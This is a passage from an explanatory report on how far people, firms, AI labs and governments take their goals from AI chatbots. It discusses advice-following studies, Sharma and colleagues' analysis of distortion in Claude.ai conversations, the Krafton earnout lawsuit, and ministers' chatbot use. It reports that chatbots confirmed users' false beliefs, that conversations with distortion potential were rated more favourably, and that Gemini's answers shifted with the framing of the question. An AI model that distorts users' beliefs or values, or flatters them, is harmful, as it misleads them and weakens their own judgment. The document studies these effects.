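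Chi and colleagues treat low ownership as a drawback, and it is one for someone who wants to get things done. But it may also protect people from goals that aren't theirs. If people feel that an AI-written goal belongs to someone else and do less to pursue it, AI systems will affect their lives less than we would expect from the number of goals those systems write. Someone who drops such a goal because "this isn't me" has used her power to decide otherwise without needing a transcript of the chat.

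This check is far from complete, since people still acted on nearly half of the AI's goals. It also works against good goals, including some that people would endorse after more thought. People's average sense of ownership of the AI's goals barely changed over two weeks, from 4.19 at the start to 4.23 at the end. The experiment was too short to show whether people come to feel that such goals are theirs over months or years.

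A more serious weakness is that the check probably depends on people knowing where a goal came from. Chi's participants watched three finished goals appear on a screen and then copied them out. In *The AI Memory Gap*, people who had put a chatbot's idea into their own words usually claimed it as their own a week later. Chi and colleagues recommend tools that guide people to word their goals themselves, which should help motivation. But if the AI suggested the aim, rewording it could also remove their sense that it came from elsewhere. Someone who wants to keep the check can write down who suggested the aim before rewording it.

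The check also requires that the person who holds the goal is the one who has to act on it. At the hospital, nurses and managers will carry out the board's aim as part of their jobs, whether or not the board members feel the aim is their own.

### Following advice on health, careers and relationships

People seem more willing to act on advice from a conversation. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,302 adults broadly representative of the UK population. Most discussed their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o for 20 minutes, while a randomly assigned control group talked to it about hobbies or interests. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal issue said they had followed the AI's advice.

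The chatbot also made suggestions to the hobby group, and 59.5% of that group said they had followed its advice. Both figures are adoption rates, which don't measure influence. The 16-point difference between them doesn't measure influence either, because the two groups were deciding about different things.

Participants were not much more cautious when more was at stake. A language model rated the advice in each conversation by how consequential it was, how hard it would be to reverse and how long it would take to carry out. More than 60% of people said they had followed high-stakes advice, as did 62% of those with the most severe problems. However, few conversations reached the top of the scale, where the rating instructions placed decisions such as marriage and divorce, so the result is better evidence about fairly serious advice than about life-changing decisions.

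People followed advice slightly more often when GPT-4o had their personal details and questionnaire answers (77.7%) than when it didn't (73.6%). They were also more likely to follow advice they had found surprising. This is only a correlation, because the researchers did not vary how surprising the advice was, but it suggests that people weren't just following advice that matched what they already had in mind.

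Following the advice didn't seem to make people better off. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal issue had slightly lower well-being than those who had talked about hobbies, but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up. People who said they had followed the advice reported greater improvements than those who hadn't, but this was equally true for advice about hobbies, so it may reflect the kind of person who follows advice.

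The main weakness is that nobody checked what participants had done. Some may have misremembered, or said they had followed the advice because they thought the researchers wanted to hear it. Someone who was told to look for a new job and updated her CV might reasonably count that as following the advice, even though her goal hadn't changed. The experiment also used only one model, first released in 2024, and measured the effect of a single conversation.

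Luettgau and colleagues did not separate advice about what to aim for from advice about how to get there. A follow-up after two or three weeks would mostly pick up quick actions, such as talking to a manager or booking an appointment, which are usually steps in a plan. The 75.6% is therefore weak evidence about how often people take top-level goals from a chatbot. It may also exceed the rates in Chi's experiment because Luettgau's participants could choose what to discuss, object to suggestions and act only on those they liked.

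### Distortion in real conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied what people do outside experiments. They analysed 1.5 million conversations held on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chatbot service, during one week in December 2025. The team, which included several Anthropic employees, used language models to rate the conversations so that people did not have to read users' private messages.

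They looked for three kinds of distortion, which they illustrate with a person deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest:

- **Reality distortion** gives the person false beliefs. For example, a chatbot convinces them that the forest is only degraded scrubland.
- **Value-judgment distortion** leads them to judge by values that aren't authentically theirs. They know the forest matters, but the conversation pressures them into ranking economic needs above it.
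- **Action distortion** leads them to act against their values. They want to protect the forest, but they ask the chatbot to write their public comment, and the comment doesn't express their view.

Value-judgment distortion is the most relevant to top-level goals, because people use their values to choose these goals. Action distortion more often concerns plans and messages. Commonly, users asked the chatbot what to write to a partner or former partner and seemed to send its text unchanged.

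A transcript rarely shows what a person's values are, so Sharma and colleagues mainly rated each conversation's potential for distortion. For value judgments, they rated the potential severe if the user systematically left moral judgments to the AI, and moderate if the user regularly treated it as the arbiter of right and wrong. Severe potential was rare. It was most common for reality distortion, at 0.076% of conversations (about 1 in 1,300), and occurred in between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 conversations for each of the other two kinds.

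About 40% of the conversations in these averages were about programming, which carried little risk. In conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 8% had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion. The rate was about 5% for health and wellness, and also for society and culture. All of these rates are approximate. More than 95% of the AI's ratings were within one level of the human ratings, but the scale had only four levels.

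In most conversations with potential for value-judgment distortion, users had asked for a verdict, such as whether they were in the wrong or whether a partner was manipulative. They rarely disputed the answer. People also defer to doctors and parents, so Sharma and colleagues count deference as a loss of control only if it leaves the person with judgments that don't reflect their own values.

In a separate set of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. This may be because people enjoy agreement, or because some want to hand over a decision. Such conversations also became more common in this set between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the chatbot or the people rating it had changed.

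Training models on these ratings alone might reward distortion. Sharma and colleagues tested this with a preference model, which scores answers during training, and 360 artificial prompts designed to invite distorting replies. Picking the highest-scoring of up to 32 answers didn't much change how common such replies were, so the preference model neither strongly encouraged nor strongly discouraged distortion.

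### Why finding no case proves little

The researchers also looked for signs that distortion had actually happened, which they call actualised distortion. They found signs of actualised reality distortion in 0.048% of the 1.5 million conversations (about 720) and of actualised action distortion in 0.018% (about 270). They found no case of actualised value-judgment distortion.

The method could hardly have detected a change in people's values, so the results are weak evidence that chatbots don't cause one. A reader can spot a false belief in a transcript by comparing it with the facts, even when the user still holds it. In most of the cases of reality distortion, the users still believed what the chatbot had confirmed. Value judgments can't be checked against facts in this way, so the researchers counted one as distorted only if the user expressed regret or resentment about it in the same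 conversation. A man who leaves his wife after a chatbot calls her toxic, and regrets it a year later, would not appear in the results.

He would be even harder to find if, like the influenced Bob, he came to approve of what had happened. The method can therefore detect people who changed their minds only if they later changed them back.

Finding no cases of this kind of distortion in 1.5 million conversations rules out little, as a rough calculation shows. If every case were visible, the result would mean, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 1 in 500,000 conversations involved it. But if only one affected person in 1,000 says so in the same conversation, the result is compatible with a rate as high as 1 in 500.

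Sharma and colleagues found no cases of actualised value-judgment distortion in the main sample, but they did find some in the conversations that users had rated, since they report an approval rate for them. Users approved of those conversations less often than average, probably because expressions of regret were among the signs the researchers looked for.

Better evidence would come from asking people about their aims before they start using a chatbot and again years later, and comparing their answers with those of people who don't use one. The longest follow-up in any of these studies was one month, and many people need longer than that to find out whether they chose the right career.

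## Evidence from business

Companies usually keep better records of their decisions than individuals do, and a lawsuit can make those records public. Records from one recent lawsuit show how a chief executive used a chatbot's advice in a dispute over as much as $250 million. There is much less evidence about how often companies take their aims from an AI system.

### The Krafton case

*Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Krafton, Inc.* (2026) is a judgment by Vice Chancellor Lori Will of the Delaware Court of Chancery, a US court that hears many corporate disputes. Krafton, a South Korean video game publisher, bought the American studio Unknown Worlds in 2021. It paid $500 million upfront and promised up to $250 million more if the studio earned enough, an arrangement called an earnout. Krafton would owe $3.12 for every dollar of revenue above $69.8 million, up to the full amount at about $150 million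 of revenue. The contract also left the studio's two founders and Ted Gill, later its chief executive, in control of operations, including when to launch games.

In May 2025, the studio was preparing to release *Subnautica 2*, the sequel to its biggest success. Krafton's finance team forecast an earnout of $191.8 million in its base case, about twice Krafton's $93.5 million valuation of the studio. Krafton's chief executive, Changhan Kim, had led the acquisition and feared that paying would make him look like a "pushover". He asked one of the founders whether there was any need to rush the release, and he began to consider dismissing the studio's leaders. On 2 June, his head of corporate development, Maria Park, warned him that if Krafton dismissed them, it would probably still owe the earnout and might also be sued.

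Kim then turned to ChatGPT, which answered that the earnout would be difficult to cancel. At ChatGPT's suggestion, he set up a task force called Project X to negotiate a deal on the earnout or else take over the studio. ChatGPT also wrote a strategy in case there was no deal. It recommended that Krafton should:

- present the dispute to fans as a matter of quality and trust
- lock down the rights to publish the game and access to its code
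- prepare materials for a legal defence
- offer key staff incentives to stay
- combine legal and financial pressure with softer offers, so that moderates at the studio would push for a compromise

Will found that Krafton "followed most of ChatGPT's recommendations" over the next month. It posted a message to fans on the studio's website, locked the studio out of its account on Steam, the online store where it planned to sell the game, and drew up legal papers. When negotiations stalled in late June, Krafton's head of strategy told Kim that a takeover might be easier, and Kim told him to set a date. Krafton dismissed Gill and the founders on 1 July.

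In March 2026, Will ruled that Krafton had broken the contract. She reinstated Gill and extended the earnout period by 258 days, but left damages to be decided later. The two sides settled at the end of June, according to The Korea Times' *Krafton, Unknown Worlds settle legal dispute over bonuses* (2026). Gill then left the studio again, as Holt (2026) reported in *Messy Subnautica 2 saga ends with Unknown Worlds CEO departing again*.

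### What Kim wanted and what ChatGPT added

The judgment allows a rough version of the tracing described earlier.

| Part of the decision | Where it first appears in Will's account |
|---|---|
| Avoid paying the earnout | Kim, in May, after the forecast |
| Dismiss the studio's leaders | Kim, before he turned to ChatGPT on 2 June |
| Set up a task force | ChatGPT |
| Lock the studio out of its publishing platform | ChatGPT, after Kim had complained that the studio controlled the release |
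| Send a public message to fans | Unclear, because Krafton's head of strategy circulated a draft on 4 June and ChatGPT also recommended appealing to fans |
| Go ahead with the takeover | Krafton's head of strategy suggested it on 27 June, and Kim agreed |

Kim's goal was to avoid the earnout, and he had it before he consulted ChatGPT. The takeover was a plan for achieving that goal. If ChatGPT had found a clause that cancelled the earnout, Kim could have left the studio's leaders in place and still avoided the payment. Will similarly describes the dismissals as one tactic that Krafton chose to achieve its goal.

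The task of Project X's members was to get a deal or take over the studio, and they judged their work by whether they did. Like the team that the pump maker sent to India, they had a top-level goal that was only a plan to the person above them. ChatGPT had more influence on their goal than on Kim's.

Kim also kept his goal when his advisers discouraged it. Park told him that dismissals probably wouldn't help, and ChatGPT's first answer was not encouraging either. If he had taken the goal from ChatGPT, he would have had little reason to keep it after that answer. He also knew of an obvious alternative, paying, so he had both the right and the practical ability to decide otherwise.

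ChatGPT may still have influenced how long Kim pursued the goal. After Park's warning, he had no promising way to avoid the earnout, and he might have given up if ChatGPT had not offered him a plan. We can't tell, partly because he deleted some of the relevant chats, including the one in which ChatGPT said the earnout would be difficult to cancel. The deletions also make it harder to know who thought of each part of the plan. They matter less for judging whose goal it was, because Krafton's notes and messages show that he objected to the earnout before 2 June. He could have consulted a chatbot even earlier, but a huge bill for a deal he was accountable for is enough to explain why he wanted to avoid it.

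The goal was still Kim's even though the plan failed. If control means setting goals and achieving them, Kim set his goal but didn't achieve it.

### What the judge did not decide

Some press coverage made the case sound like a ruling on AI advice. Gioino (2026), in *A gaming CEO asked ChatGPT how to avoid paying*, reported that Will had said executives are expected to exercise "independent human judgment" and not outsource good-faith decisions to an AI. The judgment contains no such statement. It discusses good faith mainly in relation to the studio's leaders, who could keep control of the studio only if they used that control in good faith.

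Will had to decide whether Krafton had broken its contract, and she used Kim's exchanges with ChatGPT as evidence of why the company dismissed the three leaders. A plan written by a human consultant would have served the same purpose. Dhanawade, Favia and Stanger agree in *How a Buyer’s AI Conversations Sank Its Earnout Avoidance Strategy* that the judgment sets no new legal standard for the use of AI. Sidley's *Earnouts, AI, and Equitable Remedies* draws the narrower lesson that legal privilege did not protect the advice because Kim did not get it through a lawyer, so the other side could use it as evidence.

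Gioino also wrote that Kim bypassed his own legal team. According to Will, however, Kim had brought in Krafton's legal department by the end of May, and he asked Park to contact it after ChatGPT gave a discouraging answer. This matters for judging how much Kim depended on the chatbot, because someone who also hears from lawyers and colleagues can compare its advice with theirs.

One lawsuit can't show how common this pattern is. Companies are sued when someone objects to what they did, and a plan to avoid paying $250 million is very likely to provoke an objection. If a board adopts a chatbot's proposed aim and everyone is happy with the result, nobody sues and the chat stays private.

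### Strategy advice that hardly varies

Kim told ChatGPT what he wanted. An executive who instead asks what the company should aim for gives the AI much more room to shape the goal, so it matters what AI systems tend to recommend. Romasanta, Thomas and Levina tested what models recommend when faced with seven common tensions in business strategy (*Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got "Trendslop" in Return*, 2026). The models included versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, according to IBTimes UK's *CEOs Around the World Are Getting the Same Generic Advice From AI*.

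The models mostly favoured the same side of each tension. For example, they preferred:

- differentiation, which means offering something distinctive, over commoditization, which means selling a standard product, usually on price
- augmentation, in which technology helps employees do their work, over automation, in which it replaces them
- long-term over short-term strategies

Levina reports in a summary, *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice*, that the models nearly always chose the same fashionable strategies across thousands of simulations. She and her colleagues call this "trendslop".

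Giving the models detailed descriptions of the company reduced the biases only modestly, according to *AI Strategy Consulting*, the University of Duisburg-Essen's summary of the research. Weekly AI Marketing Brief, a newsletter, puts the change at about 11% but doesn't explain what the percentage measures, so the figure is only a rough guide.

A company learns very little about itself from advice that ignores its circumstances. Suppose differentiation is the right strategy for half of all companies, and a model recommends it 95% of the time, whether or not it is right for the company asking. When a company gets this recommendation, the chance that differentiation is right for it is still 50%, the same as before it asked.

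Not all of these choices are top-level goals. Differentiation is usually a plan for making money, and a company can drop it if a low price works better. Choosing the long term over the short term is closer to a goal, because it affects what the company counts as success. A preference for augmentation could be either a plan or a goal. One employer may keep its staff because they are productive, and another because it thinks providing jobs is part of its purpose.

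### How companies could converge without intending to

If many companies defer to similar advisers, their aims could become more alike without anyone planning it. In a hypothetical group of 100 companies, 50 would choose differentiation without advice, and an AI adviser recommends it to 95% of those that ask. If a random 40 follow the adviser and the other 60 decide for themselves, we would expect 38 of the first group and 30 of the second to choose differentiation, or 68 in total. If all 100 follow the adviser, we would expect 95 to choose it.

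Nobody would have chosen that outcome, because the developers didn't set out to make companies alike and each board decided only for its own company. The change would be hard to see from inside any one company. Half of the boards that follow the recommendation would have chosen differentiation anyway, and the rest may believe that they would have. To find the 18 extra companies, someone would have to compare many companies that had the advice with many that didn't.

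Companies with similar strategies can still turn out different. Two restaurants can both try to stand out, one through its cooking and the other by staying open all night. But if both ask the same adviser how to stand out, they may choose the same way and end up alike.

Consultants, business schools and bestselling books have long spread management fashions, so none of this is entirely new. Fortune's (2026) report on the research suggests that AI assistance may be an old problem in a new medium. The researchers compare the models to a junior consultant or a recent MBA graduate. To know how much AI systems add to the problem, we would have to compare their advice with the advice companies would otherwise have received, which may also have been fashionable. A few widely used models could still have a larger effect than many consultants who disagree with each other.

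Other research suggests that AI systems' advice is less uniform on some questions. *CCD-Bench* (2025) gave 17 models dilemmas with ten possible answers, each reflecting the values of a different group of cultures. Every model chose the Nordic European answer most often, but on average only 20.2% of the time, compared with the 10% expected by chance.

The number of options affects how uniform such choices look. A model that is twice as likely to pick its favourite as any other option will pick it 18% of the time from ten options, but 67% of the time from two. A choice between two sides can therefore make a mild preference look strong, although 67% is still well short of near-uniform.

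*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports that models from different providers reason similarly about competition but differ in how willing they are to cooperate, and that these tendencies change from one generation to the next. The research covers strategic behaviour in games, not advice to companies. If the tendencies carry over, a firm that asks whether to work with a rival could be advised to pursue a different aim by a different chatbot, or by the same chatbot a year later.

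Uniform advice also makes the check suggested earlier, asking a second AI system the same question, less useful. A better check is to change the facts. The hospital board could describe an imaginary hospital with few frail patients and very long waits for surgery, and ask the adviser what that hospital should aim for. If the answer is still "keep people out of hospital", the recommendation probably had little to do with the board's own hospital.

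Romasanta and colleagues measured what AI systems recommend, not what companies adopt. Executives may ignore fashionable advice, or use a chatbot only to write up a strategy they have already chosen. The Duisburg-Essen summary urges executives to keep the authority to decide, but formal authority won't prevent convergence if they approve nearly everything the AI recommends.

### Experiments with founders and managers

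The best-known experiments with business owners also don't directly measure whether owners adopt goals proposed by AI. *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making* (Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim, 2024) used material from a start-up accelerator and a start-up competition, and found that language models could generate and evaluate strategies about as well as entrepreneurs and investors. This gives founders a reason to take an AI system's proposals seriously, but it doesn't show that founders adopt them.

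Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, randomly gave 640 small-business owners in Kenya either an AI mentor they could consult through WhatsApp or a standard business guide. Over five months, the mentor had no detectable effect on average revenue and profits. But businesses that were doing well at the start improved by roughly 15–20%, while those that were struggling did about 8–10% worse.

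This is a real example of opposite effects cancelling out in an average. The advice clearly mattered to some of these owners, but revenue and profits can't show whether it changed what they wanted. An owner who already wanted to sell more could have followed a suggestion to advertise or cut prices without changing that goal. Another owner could have adopted a new goal, such as opening a second shop, without earning more in the first five months.

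In a direct test, researchers would ask directors to write down their company's aim, then randomly assign them one of two opposing AI-written strategies. A year later, the researchers would check which aim the company was spending money on. This would combine the design of the pension experiment with a real commitment, which the existing evidence lacks.

Surveys by companies that sell AI tools are weak evidence of whose goal a business is pursuing. The sellers benefit from high figures, and an executive who reports "using AI for strategy" may have asked it to choose the company's aim or only to edit the slides. Even an accurate answer wouldn't show what the executive would have done without AI.

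### Who sets research goals at AI laboratories

AI laboratories are a useful test case because they have early access to the most capable systems and use them in their own research. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The system works under human direction, and OpenAI says that "people still set our research priorities".

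In the same month, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development. That figure is for August, up from under 1% in February. At this level of automation, Claude takes the lead in the work but people still supervise it. Anthropic did not find Claude fully autonomous on any part of the work it measured. It used its own models to make the ratings, so an outside check would make the figure more convincing.

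The 26% is the share of work that Claude leads, regardless of who set the goal. Suppose a researcher asks Claude to find out why a model gives up on long tasks. Claude designs and runs the experiments and writes up the results while the researcher supervises. Claude leads this work, but the researcher set its goal. Now suppose Claude suggests the same question in a list of ideas, and a team of people picks it and does all the work themselves. Claude doesn't lead this project, although it proposed the goal.

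The share of research goals that come from Claude could therefore be much lower or much higher than 26%. It could also stay the same while Claude's share of the work grows. Kim, Mindel and colleagues found a similar split between execution and goal shaping in the logs they studied, but lab staff may be more likely than the users in those logs to ask a model which task to take on.

OpenAI's statement is closer to the question because it is about priorities. In it, OpenAI says that people make the decisions, but not how they arrive at them. The statement would be true whether OpenAI's researchers write their priorities before consulting a model or ask a model for ten research directions and approve the top three. In the second case, the model would have a large influence on what the company studies, even though people formally set the priorities.

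AI systems could also change a laboratory's goals without proposing any. Suppose a team has two promising projects, and an AI system can do most of the work on one but very little on the other. The team may choose the first because it will produce results sooner. If many teams do this, the laboratory will study more of what its systems are good at, perhaps questions whose answers are easy to measure. Every team would have set its own priorities, and the change would not show up in the share of work that Claude leads or in a list of who proposed each project.

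Laboratories could provide much better evidence, since they keep records of their research and their use of AI systems. For a random sample of projects, they could report who first raised the research question and whether staff had written it down before consulting a model. They could also report how many of the models' proposals staff rejected, and which of their own priorities staff dropped after taking advice. To detect the indirect influence, laboratories would need to compare the projects they chose with those they passed over, and record how much of each an AI system could have done.

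## Evidence from government and policy

Ministers say, much as OpenAI does, that AI systems help with government work and that people still make the decisions. But in a democracy, voters give leaders the right to set public aims and can take it away at the next election. If a leader's aims come from a chatbot, both the leader and the voters may lose some control over those aims.

### A second opinion in Sweden

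In August 2025, Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told the newspaper Dagens Industri that he often used AI tools, including ChatGPT and the French chatbot Le Chat. Thanh Danh (2025) reported in *AI in government?* that he wanted "a second opinion" and asked questions such as "What have others done? And should we think the complete opposite?"

A second opinion implies that Kristersson already had a first, so the chatbots were probably challenging or refining his ideas. Asking what others have done is mostly a request for information about plans. Asking about the complete opposite could also call the goal into question. If a government intends to cut emissions by taxing petrol, the opposite might be to subsidise electric cars, which is another plan for the same goal, or to stop trying to cut emissions, which is a different goal. Kristersson didn't say which he meant, and nobody else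 can tell without the chats or a note of what he thought beforehand.

Kristersson's spokesman said that no security-sensitive information went into the tools and that he used them "more as a ballpark". According to Euronews, Kristersson also said that AI doesn't replace political decisions. But a leader who shares no secrets with a chatbot and makes every decision himself could still get his aims from it.

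### A president cites Gemini

South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, used an AI system to justify a decision. His government had just launched the Serious Crimes Investigation Agency, and its chief attended a Cabinet meeting on 20 October 2026. Opposition politicians said the chief should stay away because the agency might have to investigate the president or his ministers. The next day, Lee replied on X with a post headed "I asked Gemini", according to The Korea Times' *Why Gemini is at the center of Korean politics* (2026).

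UDN's *李在明稱「我問過Gemini」作施政答辯 反對派：乾脆讓AI做總統* (2026), a report from Taiwan, includes the full text of the answer from Gemini, Google's chatbot, but not Lee's question. The answer cites the law under which the president supervises the heads of all central administrative agencies. It also calls the objection sophistry and a dangerous idea that would put investigators beyond democratic control. Lee's press secretary said that Lee "only checked facts on laws with the AI", but the answer's criticism of the objection is an argument rather than a fact about the law.

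Lee had made his decision before the chat with Gemini. The Korea Times reports that he had been calling since January for the heads of investigative bodies to attend Cabinet. On 22 October, he said that he had cited Gemini, but not because he lacked the answer. His office described the attendance as the president's own "philosophy and will", according to OhmyNews' *이 대통령 "중수청 지휘감독 포기는 탄핵사유이자 직무유기"*. The Korea Times' *Investigation body chief attends Cabinet meeting for 2nd time amid controversy* (2026) reports that the agency's chief attended again on 27 October. Gemini therefore gave Lee reasons for something he had wanted for about nine months. Having the chiefs attend Cabinet is also a plan for supervising the government, not a top-level goal.

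Opposition politicians responded by asking Gemini their own questions. Kim Jae-won, of the People Power Party, asked whether the attendance could damage public trust in the investigators' neutrality. Gemini replied that the law could be read as allowing the attendance, but that it might make the investigators look less independent. When Kim added that Lee was a defendant in criminal trials, Gemini's warning became much stronger, according to OhmyNews' *대통령이 썼다고 비난하더니… 국힘 최고위 등장한 '제미나이'*. Na Kyung-won, also of the opposition, accused Lee of getting "a biased answer through a biased question".

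The answers conflict less than the politicians suggested, because attendance can be lawful and still unwise. The two sides disagreed mainly about whether to put the president's supervision of the government first, as Lee did, or the independence of investigators, as his critics did. Gemini gave each side reasons for its existing priority. Kim's exchange is a rough test of how much Gemini's answer depended on what the user told it. But politicians had little reason to publish answers they disliked, so we don't know how often Gemini disagreed with the person asking.

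Publishing such an answer may influence other people even if the answer didn't influence the leader. Segye Ilbo's *국정현안 ‘AI답변’ 근거 삼은 李대통령… 적절성 지적* warns that when a president posts an AI answer, the public may take it for a kind of ruling, although Gemini has no official role in interpreting the law.

### A minister's chat log

The magazine New Scientist used freedom of information law to obtain a record of ChatGPT questions and answers from Peter Kyle, the UK's technology secretary until September 2025. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published the text as *Plain text copy of Peter Kyle's ChatGPT history* (2025). Kyle asked ChatGPT which podcasts he should appear on, what "digital inclusion" means, how to explain antimatter, and why small and medium-sized businesses were slow to adopt AI.

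ChatGPT gave ten reasons for the slow adoption and then added a list of "Possible Solutions", which Kyle had not requested. They included awareness campaigns, government grants, training and cheap AI products for small firms. These were suggested plans for reaching a goal that Kyle's question already assumed was desirable, faster adoption. ChatGPT didn't challenge that goal, though another adviser might have asked whether a bakery with four employees needs AI at all.

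Kyle's question about digital inclusion came closer to being about a goal. ChatGPT defined digital inclusion partly by its purpose, which is to reduce barriers to access and improve people's quality of life and economic opportunities. A minister who adopts such a definition also gets a standard for judging his programmes. The log doesn't show whether Kyle adopted it, and he could have found similar wording in many reports.

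The log is also incomplete. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Peter Kyle's ChatGPT history* (2025) records that the department had refused an earlier request for the whole history. The department later released only what Kyle had asked in his official role. The released text has no dates and doesn't show what he did with the answers. In The Independent's *Tech secretary asks ChatGPT for policy advice*, a government spokesperson said that ChatGPT did not replace the advice Kyle routinely received from officials.

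According to a freedom of information response reported by Tech.eu (2026), Kyle's successor, Liz Kendall, and the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had not used chatbots for ministerial business. Both used AI privately, and Narayan used ChatGPT for "core research" and background information. Private use is hard to separate from public aims. A minister could ask a chatbot at home what AI policy should achieve and use the answer at work, and the department could still truthfully report no official use.

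### "We didn't vote for ChatGPT"

Virginia Dignum, a professor of AI ethics at Umeå University, responded to Kristersson's interview by saying "We didn't vote for ChatGPT". Voters let politicians choose public aims because they have some idea of what those politicians stand for and can remove them later. Dignum said a chatbot has no political opinions and only paraphrases views from its training. An aim that a leader takes from a chatbot may reflect those views and the developer's choices. Voters have approved neither, and they may not even know where the aim came from. Dignum also called such use a "slippery slope", because a leader who relies on AI for simple things may become too confident in it.

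The usual reply is that leaders have always taken advice from people nobody elected. Civil servants, party strategists, economists and spouses all suggest aims, and voters hold leaders responsible for the ones they adopt. Mathias Sundin, a member of Sweden's AI Commission, defended Kristersson, saying he had "used AI correctly". Sundin called language models a valuable reference because they are trained on the internet and hundreds of thousands of books.

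This reply shows that a public aim isn't illegitimate just because nobody voted for its source. But AI advisers differ from human ones in ways that matter to voters. A parliamentary committee can summon a civil servant and ask what she recommended and why. In *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), the AI ethicist Joanna Bryson wants someone to be accountable for "who did what, when", and warns that a sudden change to a model governments rely on, or pressure from the company that sells it, could change public decisions. Human advisers also often disagree, while leaders in many countries may be consulting the same few chatbots.

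The reply also assumes that the leader still listens to the other advisers. Before he took office, Lee said he relied on ChatGPT more than on his aides for data research and analysis, according to The Business Times' *AI won’t replace the president. It might govern our decisions*. If a chatbot has replaced the officials who would have caught its mistakes, the long history of unelected advisers is much less reassuring.

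Elections do little to settle the matter. Swedes voted in September 2026, 13 months after Kristersson's interview. His coalition lost its majority, but parliament confirmed him for a second term on 30 November because the left had failed to form a government (Cole, 2026, *Sweden set for new right-wing government as left fumbles grip on power*). Many saw the election as a referendum on whether the far right should be in government. A voter who disliked only the prime minister's use of chatbots could not vote on that alone.

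### What reaches the person who decides

A minister who never uses a chatbot may still depend on AI for what she knows, because officials use it to prepare what she reads. In 2025, British officials reviewing the water sector used Consult, a government AI tool, to sort more than 50,000 public responses into themes. The government told Stokel-Walker that the sorting took about two hours and cost £240, and that experts then spent 22 hours checking the results.

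If the 22 hours are a total for all the experts, they had about 1.6 seconds per response, so they can't have reread everything. If they instead read a random sample at one response a minute, they would get through 1,320 responses, or 2.6% of 50,000. If 50 people had raised a concern that the tool overlooked, there is a 26% chance that the sample would include none of them. If 500 people had raised it, the sample would almost certainly include several. This kind of check would catch large errors but could easily miss a rare concern, which can be important. The 50 people might all live beside the same polluted river, for example.

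Ruth Fox, director of the Hansard Society, says people still need to check whether the themes and sentiment in an AI summary are accurate. Even accurate themes can hide a possible aim. Suppose an AI tool files complaints about sewage in rivers under "infrastructure", together with leaking pipes and old reservoirs. A minister reads that infrastructure is the public's main concern and makes new pipes and reservoirs her aim. The complaints are filed correctly and the minister makes the decision herself, but she never considers clean rivers as a separate aim.

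The responses may also come from AI systems. Chris Schmitz, a researcher at the Hertie School in Berlin, worries about people flooding consultations and points out that people in the UK can already use an AI tool to object to planning applications. If one AI system writes thousands of similar objections and another sorts them, officials may mistake the largest theme for public opinion. Checking the sorting wouldn't reveal the problem, because the objections really would have been submitted.

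### Amendments, bills and rules

Parliaments use similar tools on proposed laws. Stokel-Walker describes how the Italian Senate uses AI to group similar amendments and flag possible attempts to delay a bill by proposing large numbers of them. Staff then compare the substance of the amendments, which is essential because amendments with almost the same wording can have very different effects. For example, changing "may" to "must" can turn a minister's power to help people into a duty to do so.

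New Zealand's law-drafting office has tested AI-written first drafts of the notes that explain each clause of a bill. The bill is written before the notes, so the AI doesn't set the bill's aim. But if a legislator reads only the notes, a badly worded one could lead her to vote for an aim she doesn't share.

AI can also help legislators achieve aims they already have. In Estonia, a member of the public built an AI tool that found errors in draft legislation. The errors had let online casinos avoid tax, costing the state about €2 million a month. The prime minister, Kristen Michal, has since suggested that parliament use AI to check bills. The aim of taxing casinos came before the tool, so people could use that aim to judge whether the tool had found a real mistake.

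ProPublica, cited by Stokel-Walker, reported that a lawyer at the US Department of Transportation described plans to use Gemini to speed up deregulation, including by drafting supporting text for new rules. The government had already chosen deregulation as its goal, so Gemini's task was to help carry it out and justify it, but Gemini could still influence the details. Suppose an official asks for a rule that spares small haulage firms some paperwork, without defining "small". If Gemini's draft sets the limit at 50 lorries and nobody discusses the figure, the AI has in effect decided which firms benefit.

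Philip Wallach, of the American Enterprise Institute, warns that judges can strike down a rule if an agency doesn't follow the required procedures. This gives agencies an incentive to check AI-written text carefully. But the reasons an agency publishes may not be the ones its officials had when they chose the rule, and AI makes it easy to produce good reasons afterwards.

### Rules that reserve decisions to people

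Some governments have rules about what officials may leave to AI. In April 2026, The Irish Times reported how Irish ministers had described their departments' rules in answers to parliamentary questions:

- **Finance:** staff should not use AI to generate official content, such as memos for the Government or ministerial speeches, and should use it only as an aid.
- **Transport:** AI may produce first drafts of some official documents, but not answers to parliamentary questions.
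- **Health:** staff may not use generative AI for official work without an approved business case.
- **Children:** staff must disclose when they have used AI to generate content.
- **Enterprise:** AI may help with research, first drafts and decisions, but staff "must make their own value judgments".

Most of these rules concern who writes the text, which a department can partly check from drafts and software logs. However, an official could ask a chatbot what the department should prioritise, put the answer into a memo in her own words and break none of the rules about generating text. The disclosure rule might not apply either, because she wrote the content and the AI supplied only the aim.

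The enterprise department's rule addresses the choice of aims, but nobody can tell from a finished memo whether the value judgments in it were the official's own. As with the English rule against deciding at another's dictation, checking compliance depends largely on what officials reveal about their thinking. The department could verify more if officials wrote down their aims before consulting an AI system and kept the prompts on file. Fox similarly calls for transparency about what officials will declare, and when and how.

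Other restrictions protect secrets. According to Segye Ilbo, South Korea's presidential office limits generative AI in its own work because it fears leaks. Such a restriction does not stop a president from asking a public chatbot about priorities, since the question need not contain anything secret.

### Whether any case shows an AI setting a public goal

| Case | What the AI did | Goal or plan | Main evidence |
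|---|---|---|---|
| Kristersson | Gave second opinions | Unclear | His own account |
| Lee | Justified a decision about Cabinet meetings | Plan | The answer he published, his office's account and news reports |
| Kyle | Suggested ways to spread AI among small firms and defined digital inclusion | Mostly plans | Part of his chat log |
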